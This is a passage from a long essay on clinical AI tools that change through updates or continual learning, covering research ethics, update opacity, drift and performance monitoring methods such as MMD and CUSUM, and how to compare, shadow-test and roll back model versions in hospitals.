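In October 2024 the *American Journal of Bioethics* published a debate about whether using a tool that learns continuously counts as medical research on patients. If it does, hospitals would need approval from an ethics board and, in many cases, the patients' consent. The Belmont Report, an American statement of research ethics from the 1970s, distinguishes medical practice, which is intended solely to benefit the individual patient, from research, which aims to produce knowledge that applies more generally.

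If training the first version of a model on patients' records is research, then continuing to train it on new patients' records seems to be research too. The patients who supply the new data usually gain nothing from it, because a locked copy of the model would have given them the same prediction.

The maker has an interest in patients' data. It might encourage doctors to use the tool on a patient with a rare disease who doesn't need it, or ask for extra tests to confirm an outcome. An implant that learns only from its own wearer, for example to predict seizures, is an exception because the learning is for that person's benefit.

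Accepting this argument would make shared models harder to justify. An update can improve a shared model on average while making it worse for some groups. Patients in those groups would bear the burdens of research that produced a version that works less well for people like them.

Hospitals might prefer to call the learning quality improvement. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers* gives an example of how this works, although the tool in it only drafts clinical notes. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology* reports that the health system ran the pilot without ethics board review because its purpose was to improve a local service, not to produce generalisable knowledge. The same reasoning might cover a model that learns from one hospital's patients for use in that hospital. It fits poorly when the maker puts what the model has learned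 into a product for other hospitals. Binkley, Meda and de Lara (2024), in *Discerning the Nature of MAMLS*, raise the possibility that such learning is both research and quality improvement. (MAMLS stands for medical adaptive machine learning systems.)

*How Should We Regulate Adaptive Machine Learning Systems In Medicine* (Mitchell, 2024) summarises a commentary by Anthony Weiss, the chief medical officer at Beth Israel Deaconess. Weiss proposes that hospitals treat an adaptive system as another learning healthcare provider rather than a device, and supervise it as senior doctors supervise trainees, because people and machines are both fallible, biased and constantly adapting.

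Close supervision would catch some errors, but supervising a model through updates is different from supervising a trainee. A supervisor can ask a trainee why she has changed her approach. Unlike a trainee, a model can also lose a skill overnight through catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old.

Ethics review would do little about update opacity either. It protects the patients whose data train the tool, but it would not correct a doctor's outdated mental model of the tool.

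The debate currently concerns few tools. According to *Who moved my scan?*, makers switch off learning in many healthcare AI systems at deployment to avoid needing a new FDA approval. *Diagnosing Diabetic Retinopathy With Artificial Intelligence* suggests that this is important for patients to know if they fear becoming research subjects during a routine examination. If a tool does keep learning, a hospital could openly treat that learning as research. *Rethinking clinical trials for medical AI with dynamic deployments of adaptive systems* proposes using such tools in one arm of a clinical trial and comparing those patients with a control group.

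### Explanations that compare two versions

An explanation of an update would have to show why the current version gave one patient diagnosis y when the previous version gave a similar patient diagnosis z. Philosophers call this a bi-factual question, meaning one about why different things happened in two cases. Hatherley recommends developing software to answer such questions but notes that researchers have given them little attention.

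The simplest approach would be to run both versions on the same patient, work out how much each input contributed to each output, and subtract one set of contributions from the other. In the sepsis example, this would show that lactate's contribution had fallen from 25 points to 9, or age's from 21 to 5. Using the same patient matters because if the doctor compares a new patient with one she remembers, differences between the patients may account for part of the change.

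However, these explanations only approximate what a model does, and subtracting one from another can add their errors together. If each figure may be wrong by five points, the difference between two of them may be wrong by ten. An apparent fall of six points might therefore not be real, while a fall of 16 would be larger than the possible error.

The explanations can also mislead people. Hatherley cites studies in which explanation software produced reassuring results for untrained models, and in which explanations made users overconfident. A doctor who sees a plausible reason for a change may accept a new error more readily than she would without one, and she would also have more to read. These are reasons to test the approach on clinicians before relying on it, and to try it first with the staff who review updates, since they have more time.

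### Models that people can read

An interpretable model, such as a short decision tree or a score that adds a few points for each finding, is simple enough for users to follow from input to output. Users can compare two versions of such a score line by line, as they can with a guideline. Hatherley suggests that choosing interpretable models could eliminate update opacity and may often be the best option until other remedies improve.

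Hatherley and Sparrow describe a well-known case in which a model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low risk. Asthma did correlate with lower risk in the training data, but this was because hospitals had given those patients more intensive care. If an update to a points score introduced the same error, the new version would give asthma negative points, and any doctor who read it could object. In a neural network, the error could go unnoticed until patients were harmed.

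But an interpretable model is not necessarily stable. The least compatible update in Bansal and colleagues' experiments was to a logistic regression, one of the simpler types of model, and Bilionis and colleagues also saw predictions flip with a logistic regression. Retraining can also make the rule look very different while barely changing anyone's total, by moving points between closely related inputs such as weight and body mass index. And although users can see that the points for asthma have changed, they still have to find out why.

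Hatherley points out that researchers dispute the usual objection to simpler models, which is that they are less accurate. Hatherley also notes that a slightly less accurate tool might lead to better decisions if doctors understood it. The loss of accuracy seems to depend on the task. With 5,000 training cases, Bansal and colleagues' neural network beat logistic regression by 0.07 in AUROC at predicting deaths in hospital but by only 0.01 at predicting reoffending. Nobody has yet shown that better understanding makes up for a loss of 0.07. A points score is a more realistic choice for a sepsis tool that uses a dozen measurements than for a tool that reads CT scans.

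### Understanding as access to information

The alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital followed simple written rules, so they were about as interpretable as software gets. Yet this simplicity did not help the hospital's doctors when the lead test reminder stopped appearing, and nobody could say why it had stopped until Wright and colleagues restored old backup tapes. This was hardly a case of update opacity as originally defined, because an expert with both versions of the rule could have explained the difference at once.

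Ferrario and Hatherley revise the idea in a way that covers such cases. They describe update opacity as a failure of epistemic accessibility, meaning that people can't get or use the information they need about a change. It can happen in three ways:

- The information doesn't exist in a usable form, as with the incomplete logs for the lead test reminder.
- The information exists, but the user can't reach it in time, perhaps because it is in a technical file or in another department.
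- The user has the information but can't make use of it. A clinician gains nothing from learning that overnight retraining shifted a model's weights.

On this account, opacity depends on the user as well as the model, so the same update may be clear to the engineer who made it and opaque to the nurse who receives the model's alerts. The account also covers changes to thresholds, data feeds, screens and procedures for human oversight, provided they affect the outputs or how users should interpret them. Even an interpretable model can therefore be opaque to its users if nobody tells them that the threshold has changed.

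Ferrario and Hatherley take "say why" to mean understanding enough about a change to identify what matters, communicate it and act on it, which requires less than a full explanation. The problem then becomes which changes to report, when and to whom, rather than how the model works, and they propose a disclosure rule for deciding this. They reject reporting every change, because that would overwhelm users, and stopping updates, because tools would go out of date.

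This goal is more achievable, but it leaves part of the original problem unsolved. Suppose the hospital tells the readmission doctor that the new version makes more errors on elderly patients. She can now act on the change, so she has much of what she needs by the revised standard, but she still can't tell whether the prediction for the 81-year-old is wrong. If the tool is wrong about 20 of her 400 elderly patients, she would have to check all 400 to find them.

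Seeing the old version's output next to the new version's would help her more. In this example, the old version made no errors on elderly patients, so the two versions disagree on exactly the 20 patients the new one gets wrong. In real updates, the disagreements rarely match the errors so exactly, but the comparison would still show her which patients to check, even if nobody could explain why the versions differ.

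## Monitoring data, outputs and outcomes

A doctor who sees a few of a tool's predictions each week is unlikely to notice when the tool changes. A hospital or maker can do better by pooling the records of all the tool's patients and testing them for change. Guan and colleagues divide this work into data monitoring and model monitoring. Data monitoring compares data from new patients with data from earlier ones. Model monitoring compares the tool's recent outputs with its earlier outputs or, once staff know the patients' outcomes, checks the tool's accuracy. Hospitals can also track how often clinicians override the tool.

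### What each kind of monitoring can detect

The table shows what each kind of monitoring picks up when only one thing changes.

| What staff monitor | New mix of patients or scanners | New version or threshold, same patients | Same findings now mean a different risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Usually detects it | Detects nothing | Detects nothing |
| Outputs | Detects it if the scores move | Detects it if the scores or the number of alerts move | Detects nothing |
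| Outcomes | Detects any loss of accuracy, after a delay | Detects any loss of accuracy, after a delay | Detects it, after a delay |
| Clinicians' overrides | Detects it if clinicians disagree more or less often | Detects it if clinicians disagree more or less often | Detects it if clinicians realise |

Output monitoring, the middle column, matters most for updates. Data monitoring compares patients with other patients and doesn't use the tool's decision rule. If the maker of a sepsis model installs a new version overnight and the same kinds of patients keep arriving, data monitoring won't detect the change, even if the new version's predictions are no better than chance.

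Output monitoring would pick up many updates, such as a lower threshold that doubles the number of alerts. But it can miss an update that swaps one group of flagged patients for another, as Fibresolve's did. Tracking outcomes would probably have missed that update too, because it barely changed accuracy. Someone had to run both versions on the same cases to find the ten patients whose results changed.

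Monitoring inputs, outputs and accuracy together helps staff work out what happened. If the outputs jump while the inputs look the same, someone has probably changed the rule. If both change, a new scanner or a new mix of patients is more likely. If neither changes but accuracy falls, the link between findings and disease may have changed.

### Comparing two batches of patients

Most data monitoring relies on a two-sample test. Staff compare a recent batch of data with a reference batch, such as last year's X-rays, and calculate how unlikely the differences would be if both came from the same source. Comparing averages isn't enough, because different populations can have the same average. If every patient used to be 60 and now half are 40 and half are 80, the average age is still 60.

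Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) catches such changes by comparing patients in pairs. A formula called a kernel gives each pair a similarity between 0 and 1, and then:

MMD² = (average similarity within the old batch) + (average similarity within the new batch) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)

Suppose the similarity is 1 for two patients of the same age and 0 otherwise. In the old batch every pair matches, so the average is 1. In the new batch half of the pairs match, so the average is 0.5. No old patient matches a new one, so the average across the two batches is 0 and MMD² is 1 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.5. If the ages had stayed the same, MMD² would be 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. Real monitoring systems use a graded similarity, so that patients of 60 and 61 count as nearly alike, and they compare many measurements at once.

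Chance alone makes any two batches differ a little. Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026), in *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, describe the usual way to allow for this. They took 200 chest X-rays from each of two batches, pooled them, split them at random into two groups of 200, and recalculated the discrepancy. They repeated the random split 999 times. If fewer than about 5% of the splits give a discrepancy as large as the real one, most researchers would say the data have shifted.

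Comparing raw X-rays doesn't work well because each has too many pixels, so software first condenses each image into a shorter list of numbers. One option is to run the images through a prediction model and compare its predictions. If that model is a frozen copy kept for this purpose, the comparison will miss an update to the tool clinicians are using.

### Shifts that do no harm

Badea and colleagues tested whether an alarm means that a model's predictions have got worse. They altered X-rays in 30 ways, including blurring, rotating and darkening them, and gave them to two public chest X-ray models. A test on the models' internal representation of each image raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, compared with 52% for a test on the models' outputs.

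They then changed the internal representation directly, but only in ways that the models' final layer discards, so every output stayed the same. The representation test raised an alarm all six times, and the output test never did. A hospital using the representation test would have investigated six shifts that could not have affected any patient.

The best type of signal depended on how performance was measured. Three signals based on outputs predicted the loss in the Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities) better than simple baselines, and neither signal based on the internal representation did. But for losses in AUROC, a signal based on the internal representation ranked best. Both models also fell short on these images of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, so the experiment tests monitoring methods and can't show how often alarms are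 harmless in a hospital.

Data from real patients can also shift while a model's performance stays almost the same. In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) used 239,235 chest X-rays taken before and after COVID-19 arrived at a three-site hospital system in Mississauga, Ontario. The average AUROC of their model, which was used to detect 14 conditions, barely changed during the first wave. A test that combined the images with the model's outputs did detect a shift, although with a delay.

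That alarm detected a real change in the patients, so it wasn't false. An average over 14 conditions can also hide a fall in one of them. When Kore and colleagues artificially altered the mix of hospital sites, the average scores changed by less than 3%, and the scores for single conditions were the most likely to change. They recommend paying for expert labels and measuring accuracy again after a data alarm, which makes sense for a hospital that can't afford to label cases all the time.

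The combined test's sensitivity depended on which patients became more common and on how many images were in each batch. With 4,000 images, it detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it didn't detect an increase in patients over 65 until the increase reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference. With 500 images, the test never came close to detecting a rise in the share of men, and with 4,000 it detected the rise only at 40%. A large radiology provider takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months.

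### Seven hospitals in Toronto

Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied the same ideas to the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards at seven Toronto hospitals between January 2010 and August 2020. Every 24 hours, their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They trained it on data up to 2018 and simulated its use from 2019.

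To choose a detector, the researchers added artificial shifts to the data and compared several methods. The best one ran patients' data through a trained model and used maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) to compare its predictions for the old and new groups. It didn't need to know which patients had died, which matters because deaths are fairly rare and it can take months to record enough of them.

The detector found shifts between age groups and for patients who came from nursing homes or other acute care hospitals, but not between men and women. It also found a shift when the researchers moved a model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not when they moved one from academic hospitals to community ones. Two hospitals had switched to a more sensitive troponin test, which measures heart damage, but the switch produced no detectable shift.

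At another hospital, doctors began ordering fewer of two other blood tests, BNP (for heart failure) and D-dimer (for blood clots), and the detector responded to both changes. (The paper is inconsistent about which fell first.) Although nobody had altered the model or the tests themselves, the model's AUROC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12 after these shifts. For patients with diseases of the nervous system, it fell by 0.26 after the change in BNP tests.

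The length of the time window can determine whether monitoring detects a shift. When the researchers compared the whole pandemic period with earlier data, they found no shift. With a 14-day window that moved forward one day at a time, they found shifts in April 2020, during the first wave. A long window includes more patients but can dilute a short disturbance until it is undetectable.

Subasri and colleagues also used the detector to decide when to retrain the model, which worked better than retraining at fixed intervals. The best settings used the latest 60 days of data, tested 1,000 hospital stays at a time and required strong evidence of a shift (a p-value below 0.01). Training for too long erased what the model had learned earlier.

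The paper reports that retraining raised AUROC by 0.44 over a locked model during the pandemic, which is hard to believe. Because AUROC can't exceed 1, the locked model would have had to score 0.56 or less, close to guessing, yet the paper lists its scores as 0.75 to 0.87 in five groups of diagnoses. The study is reasonable evidence that retraining helped, but not of the size of the benefit. It was also a simulation in which no clinician saw the predictions, so they could not affect the records later used for retraining.

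Retraining after an alarm also changes the decision rule for patients unaffected by the shift. The researchers measured whether the new versions were more accurate, but did not report how many patients each version got wrong that the previous one had got right.

### Adding up small increases in error

Once outcomes are known, staff can track the error rate itself. The simplest method is to raise an alarm after any unusually bad week, but a lasting rise may never produce a week bad enough. A cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week:

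Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k)

Here xₜ is the error rate in week t, μ is the normal error rate, and k is an allowance for harmless variation. The sum S starts at zero and can't go below it, so a run of good weeks doesn't build up a negative total that would hide later errors. Staff investigate when S passes an alarm level, h.

Suppose a tool is normally wrong about 10% of patients, the allowance is 2 percentage points and the alarm level is 10. A weekly error rate above 12% then adds to the sum, and a rate below 12% reduces it.

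| Week | Error rate | Excess over 12% | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 14% | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 15% | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 16% | 4 | 9 |
| 5 | 15% | 3 | 12 (alarm) |

No single week here is unusual. With 100 patients a week, an error rate of 10% typically varies by about 3 percentage points by chance. A common rule raises an alarm only if the rate rises by three times that amount, which would take a week at 19%. The CUSUM chart raises an alarm because four fairly bad weeks in a row are much less likely to happen by chance than one.

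A lower alarm level finds problems sooner but also raises more false alarms. For the same tool with 100 patients a week, the trade-off is approximately:

| Alarm level | Average time between false alarms | Average time to detect a rise from 10% to 15% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45 weeks | 2 to 3 weeks |
| 10 | 7 years | 4 weeks |
| 15 | 50 years | 6 weeks |

An alarm level of 10 looks like a good choice for this tool, since it almost eliminates false alarms and delays detection by a week or two. The same settings would work poorly at a small hospital. With only 20 patients a week, chance moves the weekly error rate by almost 7 points, and a false alarm would occur about every 12 weeks.

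The times in the table also assume that staff learn the outcomes at once. If the tool predicts death within 30 days, detection takes about a month longer. Kore and colleagues point out that the change in patients may also make labels wrong if hospitals generate them automatically, for example by having software read clinical notes.

Staff also have to choose which performance measure to track. *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the methods that researchers have proposed. Researchers most often chose familiar measures such as AUROC, sensitivity and positive predictive value, and usually gave little reason for the choice. One proposal divides positive predictive value by prevalence to allow for changes in how common the disease is.

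This does not fully solve the problem. In the earlier example of a disease that became half as common, positive predictive value fell from 47% to 30% although the tool had not changed. Dividing by prevalence gives 4.7 before and 5.9 after, so the tool seems to have improved. Sensitivity and specificity would have stayed the same, but staff can calculate them only if they know what happened to the patients whom the tool did not flag.

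### Two commercial X-ray tools in British hospitals

Many hospitals can't get outcomes quickly enough to do any of this. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a system that doesn't need outcomes. They ran two commercial chest X-ray tools on past images at two National Health Service (NHS) trusts, 898 at one and 564 at the other. In this federated system, each trust processed its own images and shared only summary results, which reached the dashboard in about 20 seconds.

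The system flagged 78 of the 898 images (8.7%) at the first site as unusual. The team says 90% of these had genuine problems, most often a badly positioned patient. Finding these problems could help a radiology department improve its images, but the number of flagged images isn't evidence of drift, because the team had set the cut-off so that nearly a tenth of the images would exceed it in any case.

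To monitor outputs, the system used a CUSUM chart adjusted for age and sex. It estimated how likely each patient was to receive a given finding, then added up evidence that the odds had doubled or halved. One tool began to report one finding more often than expected and two less often. The other began to report one finding more often.

These signals may be due to chance. Each chart had a 5% risk of a false alarm, and the team didn't correct for running many of them. A tool with 20 findings would need 40 charts to cover increases and decreases, and on average two of those would raise a false alarm. Neither maker updated its tool during the study, so the results also don't show whether the system can detect a rule change.

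The system also recorded whether clinicians accepted the tools' results. At each site, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. At the first site, where experienced radiographers worked in dedicated sessions, agreement started at about 72% and did not rise. At the other, trainee radiologists fitted the reviews around their clinical duties, and agreement, estimated from the team's model, rose from about 70% to about 83%.

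Rising agreement could mean that the trainees were learning when to trust the tool, or that they had stopped checking it. Luis and colleagues could not tell which because they had no confirmed diagnoses. No individual reader's record went outside the limits for normal variation. Override rates are quick and cheap to collect, but they stay the same in the most worrying case, where a new version makes new errors and clinicians accept them.

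The first and last authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform, but the study does report an embarrassing failure. The platform deleted its raw data after 30 days, and nobody had extracted the second site's data by then, so the results on images and outputs cover only one of the two trusts.

### When clinicians act on the predictions

Outcome data can mislead staff even when they are complete and prompt. When clinicians act on a tool's correct predictions and prevent some of the events, the tool appears to overestimate risk. Andersen and colleagues warn that this can look like declining performance even though the tool's performance is stable.

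As with retraining, checking the tool only on untreated patients leaves mostly low-risk patients in the sample, and the mix changes as clinicians come to trust the tool.

Suppose a tool is wrong about 5% of low-risk patients and 30% of high-risk ones. If the untreated patients are half low-risk and half high-risk, its overall error rate among them is 17.5%. Clinicians then start to act on more of its warnings, so that only a tenth of the untreated patients are high-risk. The error rate falls to 7.5%, although the tool hasn't changed. Even if its error rate had also doubled in both groups, the overall rate would be 15%, and the tool would still seem to have improved.

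*Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by comparing patients with the same predicted risk. (Performativity is the effect of a prediction on the outcome it predicts.) The method checks whether untreated patients with a predicted risk of 40%, for example, still deteriorate as often as they used to, rather than how often the tool is wrong overall. It doesn't matter for this comparison that such patients have become rarer in the untreated group.

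They prove that this works if either of two conditions holds:

- Among patients with the same predicted risk, the decision to treat has nothing to do with how the patient would fare without treatment. If clinicians also consider other recorded facts, such as age, staff can compare patients who match on those too.
- Clinicians do select patients on something that the records don't show, but the resulting bias stays the same over time.

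The second condition can plausibly be met in practice. Suppose clinicians can tell at the bedside which of the patients rated at 40% look sickest, and they treat those. Only 30% of the untreated patients deteriorate. If that rate later rises to 45%, staff can infer that the underlying risk has risen by 15 points, as long as clinicians are still choosing patients in the same way. An update could break this condition by leading clinicians to select patients differently. The bias would then change along with the tool, and staff might mistake one change for the other.

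Feng and colleagues developed another form of CUSUM chart to track the comparison over time. It adds up how far each new outcome departs from the earlier relationship between predicted risk and outcome. It also adjusts its alarm level as patients arrive, because the patient mix keeps changing and staff have only an estimate of the tool's initial performance.

In simulations, the more clinicians trusted the tool, the longer it usually took to detect that patients' risks had changed. The risks had changed most for patients with the highest predicted risk, and fewer of those patients went untreated when trust was higher. An alternative method, which gives extra weight to the few untreated high-risk patients, never detected the change when trust was high. A tool that clinicians follow closely can therefore be the hardest to check, which strengthens the case for withholding its scores for some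 patients where that is ethical.

The researchers then tried their method on records of 2,434 surgical patients in San Francisco, using a model that predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. They began monitoring a locked version in mid-December 2019, and the alarm came in late 2020. By then the hospital had changed how it gave anti-nausea drugs, and the pandemic had changed which patients had surgery. When they retrained the model continually, there was no alarm and AUROC rose from 0.54 to 0.59.

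This is weak evidence for continual retraining. An AUROC of 0.54 is barely better than guessing, and monitoring of the retrained version started about ten months later than monitoring of the locked one, so the two faced different circumstances. The researchers also had to assume that the first of their two conditions held. The chart shows only whether predicted risks match outcomes, so it would not detect a model that stayed well calibrated through every update but changed which patients it flagged.

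### Tools that report without a radiologist

Radiology departments already have one good source of outcomes in the radiologist's report. If the tool calls a chest X-ray normal and the radiologist finds a tumour, an audit can count the discrepancy. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) considers what happens when a tool reports normal X-rays by itself. An audit then can't count discrepancies because there is no radiologist's report to compare with the tool's.

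British rules on medical radiation currently require a human to sign off each report, but Oxipit already has European certification for a tool that clears normal X-rays without human sign-off. Such tools could reduce workload. In studies, they have detected more than 99% of abnormal X-rays while clearing between 28% and 67% of normal ones.

Nash and colleagues suggest that radiologists reread a random sample of the X-rays the tool has cleared. They doubt that reports of harm would be enough, because staff report few incidents involving medical devices.

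Random rereading would catch a gross failure, but it would be slow to reveal anything smaller because missed disease should be rare. Suppose a tool clears 1,000 X-rays a week and misses something important in two of them. A radiologist who rereads 50 a week will find a missed case about once every ten weeks. If the tool's rate of missed cases then doubles, she would need about 11,700 X-rays from before the change and as many from after it to detect the increase reliably, by the formula used earlier for alerts. Rereading the second set at 50 a week would take four and a half years.

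Rereading every X-ray would cut this to 12 weeks but defeat the purpose of the tool. Hospitals would do better to pool their samples. Fifty hospitals that each reread 50 X-rays a week would need less than five weeks, provided they all used the same version and threshold. Each hospital could also track the share of X-rays that the tool clears, which needs no rereading and would quickly show a large change in the tool's behaviour.

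### Who has the time and skills

Official bodies generally agree that AI should be monitored after deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology treats this monitoring as central to managing AI's risks. But Andersen and colleagues found that such bodies give hospitals little or no advice on which methods to use. From more than 13,000 records, their review identified 39 sources that described a method in enough detail to include. Only nine reported any test or use of the method in clinical practice, and only one was a guideline.

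The review's searches ended in November 2023, and others have published working examples since. Luis and colleagues list three, from the Mayo Clinic, Stanford and the diagnostics company Unilabs. The Mayo Clinic's radiologists have daily, weekly and yearly checks with automatic alerts. All three are large organisations with specialist staff, so they are a poor guide to what an ordinary hospital does.

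According to Luis and colleagues, monitoring often still consists of informal feedback, occasional audits and incident reports. They say that many institutions lack the computer systems and specialists to do more, and that hospitals and makers are often unclear about who is responsible. Wright and colleagues' older survey is consistent with this, since few of the hospital officers surveyed had found faults in their alerts by reviewing performance reports.

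Besides the software, hospitals have to pay for someone to connect it to the records system, for clinicians to confirm diagnoses, and for staff to investigate every alarm. A hospital that runs ten tools with four CUSUM charts each would have about 46 false alarms a year at the lowest alarm level in the table above, or nearly one a week. At the middle level it would have about six a year, which a small team could handle.

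Luis and colleagues argue that a shared platform could spare each hospital from building its own monitoring system for every tool. They leave costs and staffing for future research, so it isn't clear whether a platform would be cheaper or who would pay for it. Makers know their own tools best and could do the monitoring instead, but they may not see how a particular hospital's scanners, patients or staff affect the results.

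Better record-keeping would cost much less. If a hospital stored the version number and threshold with every output, and kept those records for years instead of 30 days, staff who saw alerts double one day could check at once whether someone had just changed the tool.

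## Comparing versions and telling clinicians what changed

A version number stored with each output shows staff when a tool changed, but not which patients now get a different result. To find out, someone has to run the old and new versions on the same cases. The hospital or the maker then has to decide which differences clinicians need to hear about.

### Replaying stored cases

The simplest way to compare versions is to run each one on the same past cases, so that only the decision rule differs.

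In *Comparison of different Lunit INSIGHT CXR software versions when reading chest radiographs*, Codlin, Vo and colleagues (2025) compared two versions of a commercial tool that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis (TB). They used X-rays from 2,708 people in Ho Chi Minh City, 280 of whom had TB according to a sputum test. In a screening programme, people who score above the threshold then have that test.

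| Version and threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | People sent for a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version, 0.217 | 90.4% | 45.8% | 1,568 |
| New version, 0.217 | 96.4% | 23.1% | 2,138 |
| New version, 0.480 | 90.4% | 43.2% | 1,633 |

The new version ranked people slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.78 instead of 0.76. But its scores were generally higher, and the median rose from 0.35 to 0.61. A programme that kept the old threshold would have tested 570 more people and found 17 more cases, or about 34 extra tests for each extra case. With a threshold of 0.480, the two versions performed almost identically. (The set contains few people with normal X-rays, so specificity would probably be higher in ordinary screening.)

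An update can also lower scores. Qin, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing different versions of computer-aided detection products when reading chest X-rays*, ran 12,890 X-rays from Dhaka through old and new versions of two other TB tools, CAD4TB and qXR. To keep detecting 90% of cases, the new version of CAD4TB needed a threshold of 50 instead of 62, while qXR's threshold barely changed. If a programme had left CAD4TB's threshold at 62, sensitivity would have dropped from 90% to 88% or less. The tool would also have flagged fewer people, so there would have been no extra alerts to prompt complaints.

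### Counting flips by subgroup

Totals like these can stay the same even when individual results have flipped. At its new threshold, the new Lunit version detected 253 of the 280 people with TB, as many as the old one, but not necessarily the same people. Each version missed 27, so the new version could have missed anywhere from none to 27 of the people the old one detected.

Staff therefore need to count how many patients gained or lost a flag, and to do so separately for each group of patients. Suppose a hospital replays 1,000 cases, 100 of them with the disease, through two versions of an invented tool:

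| Age | Patients | Flagged by old version | Flagged by new version | Lost a flag | Gained a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over 75 | 200 | 60 | 76 | 4 | 20 |
| 75 and under | 800 | 165 | 150 | 25 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 225 | 226 | 29 | 30 |

Suppose a tool's sensitivity rises from 90% to 91% and its specificity stays at 85%. The total number of flags rises by only one, but 59 patients get a different result, and the tool now flags 38% of patients over 75 instead of 30%.

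Staff can count flips without knowing anyone's diagnosis. To learn which version was right more often, they need the diagnoses of only those 59 patients, because both versions gave the same result for each of the other 941. A full compatibility score takes more work, since it also depends on how many cases the old version got right.

A small group can still hide a problem. If none of the 200 patients over 75 had lost a flag, the true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. (A standard approximation for the upper limit, when an event hasn't occurred, is three divided by the number of cases.)

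The maker must not train the new version on the replay set. Qin and colleagues gave the developers no access to their X-rays before or after the test. In *Training the diagnostic artificial intelligence in thyroid sonography*, a manufacturer improved its software partly with data from Mainz, which apparently came from the study itself. The researchers then re-ran their saved scans through the new version. Agreement with the human assessor improved, but some of the gain may have come from training on those same scans. Better evidence comes from 23 new patients, for whom the software and the assessor agreed on 32 of 33 nodules.

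The same study shows that outputs from two versions don't always match up one to one. In the first 110 patients, the old version found 176 nodules and the updated version found 194. Anyone counting flips would first have to match the nodules between versions.

Comparing versions sometimes shows that the older one was faulty. *Reliability and prognostic value of radiomic features* compared versions of three programs that extract measurements from medical scans. Versions of one program gave different results, and its developers, when told, traced the difference to a data-processing error in the older version.

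### Running the new version in shadow

A replay set goes out of date. It has no images from a scanner the hospital bought last month, and stored files may not pass through the same data feed as live ones. A shadow run tests the new version on current patients through the live data feed, while clinicians still see only the old version's output.

A model can perform much worse on live cases than on stored ones. The kidney model in *The silent trial* had an AUROC of 0.90 before its shadow run but 0.50 during it, which is no better than guessing. After the team corrected the problems it found, the model's AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of live cases.

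Staff can count flips from the first day of a shadow run, but judging which version is more accurate is harder. Clinicians act on the old version's alerts and prevent some of the events it predicted, so some of its correct alerts look like false alarms. Nobody acts on alerts that only the new version produces, so treatment doesn't make those alerts look wrong, and the comparison is biased towards the new version.

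Hospitals already use shadow runs when they introduce a tool. According to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, an NHS team ran its AI system in shadow first and used the results to choose the system's settings and prepare its safety documents. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* treats a shadow run as a separate stage before clinical use, with checks for bias in each subgroup.

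It is less clear how often anyone does this for an update. The review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt and retire models in routine practice. It cites another review from 2026 that found no formal guidance on silent evaluation. Codlin and colleagues think TB programmes are unlikely to run two versions in parallel.

### Staged release and rollback

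After a shadow run, a hospital can release the new version on one ward before the others. This limits the harm from a serious fault. It also shows how clinicians respond to the new version, which a shadow run can't do. One ward is usually too small to reveal a modest loss of accuracy quickly, but a jump in alerts would show up within days.

During the release, a doctor who covers two wards may be using two versions that look the same. The screen should at least show which version is running.

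If something goes wrong with a new version, staff can restore the old one, which engineers call a rollback. Ferrario and Hatherley list rollback among the standard responses in machine learning operations (MLOps), the engineering practice of keeping deployed models running. A hospital should decide before the release what would trigger a rollback, because afterwards it will face pressure to wait for more data.

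Rolling back an update isn't always safe. If the maker updated the tool because new scanner software had changed the images, the old version will still handle those images badly. Clinicians who have begun to adjust to the new version will also have to adjust again, so they need to hear about a rollback as much as about an update.

### What the version record has to contain

Replays and rollbacks require an old version that still runs, which takes more than a saved file of the model's weights. Li and Plebani (2026), in *Metrological and Algorithmic Traceability of Machine Learning in Laboratory Medicine*, recommend that every clinical release have a locked model version and a record of the data and supporting software used to build it. The record also needs to cover thresholds, data-processing code, definitions of the inputs and connections to other systems. Li and Plebani want the maker's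 performance claims reassessed if someone changes a threshold or the way an input reaches the model.

They suggest keeping all this, along with validation results and a history of later changes, in a digital "traceability dossier". To compare versions, it would also help to record when each ward switched and which patients' results flipped in the replay. With such a record, the team at Brigham and Women's Hospital would not have needed backup tapes to find out why a reminder had stopped appearing.

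Version numbers are easy to get wrong. Codlin and colleagues' paper gives the newer Lunit version as both 3.9.0.1 and 3.9.1.0, and the older one as both 3.1.0.0 and 3.2.0.0. Having software attach the number to each output is safer than having staff type it.

### Deciding which updates to announce

Clinicians would soon stop reading if makers announced every difference that a replay revealed. Makers could use Ferrario and Hatherley's disclosure rule to pick out the updates clinicians need to hear about.

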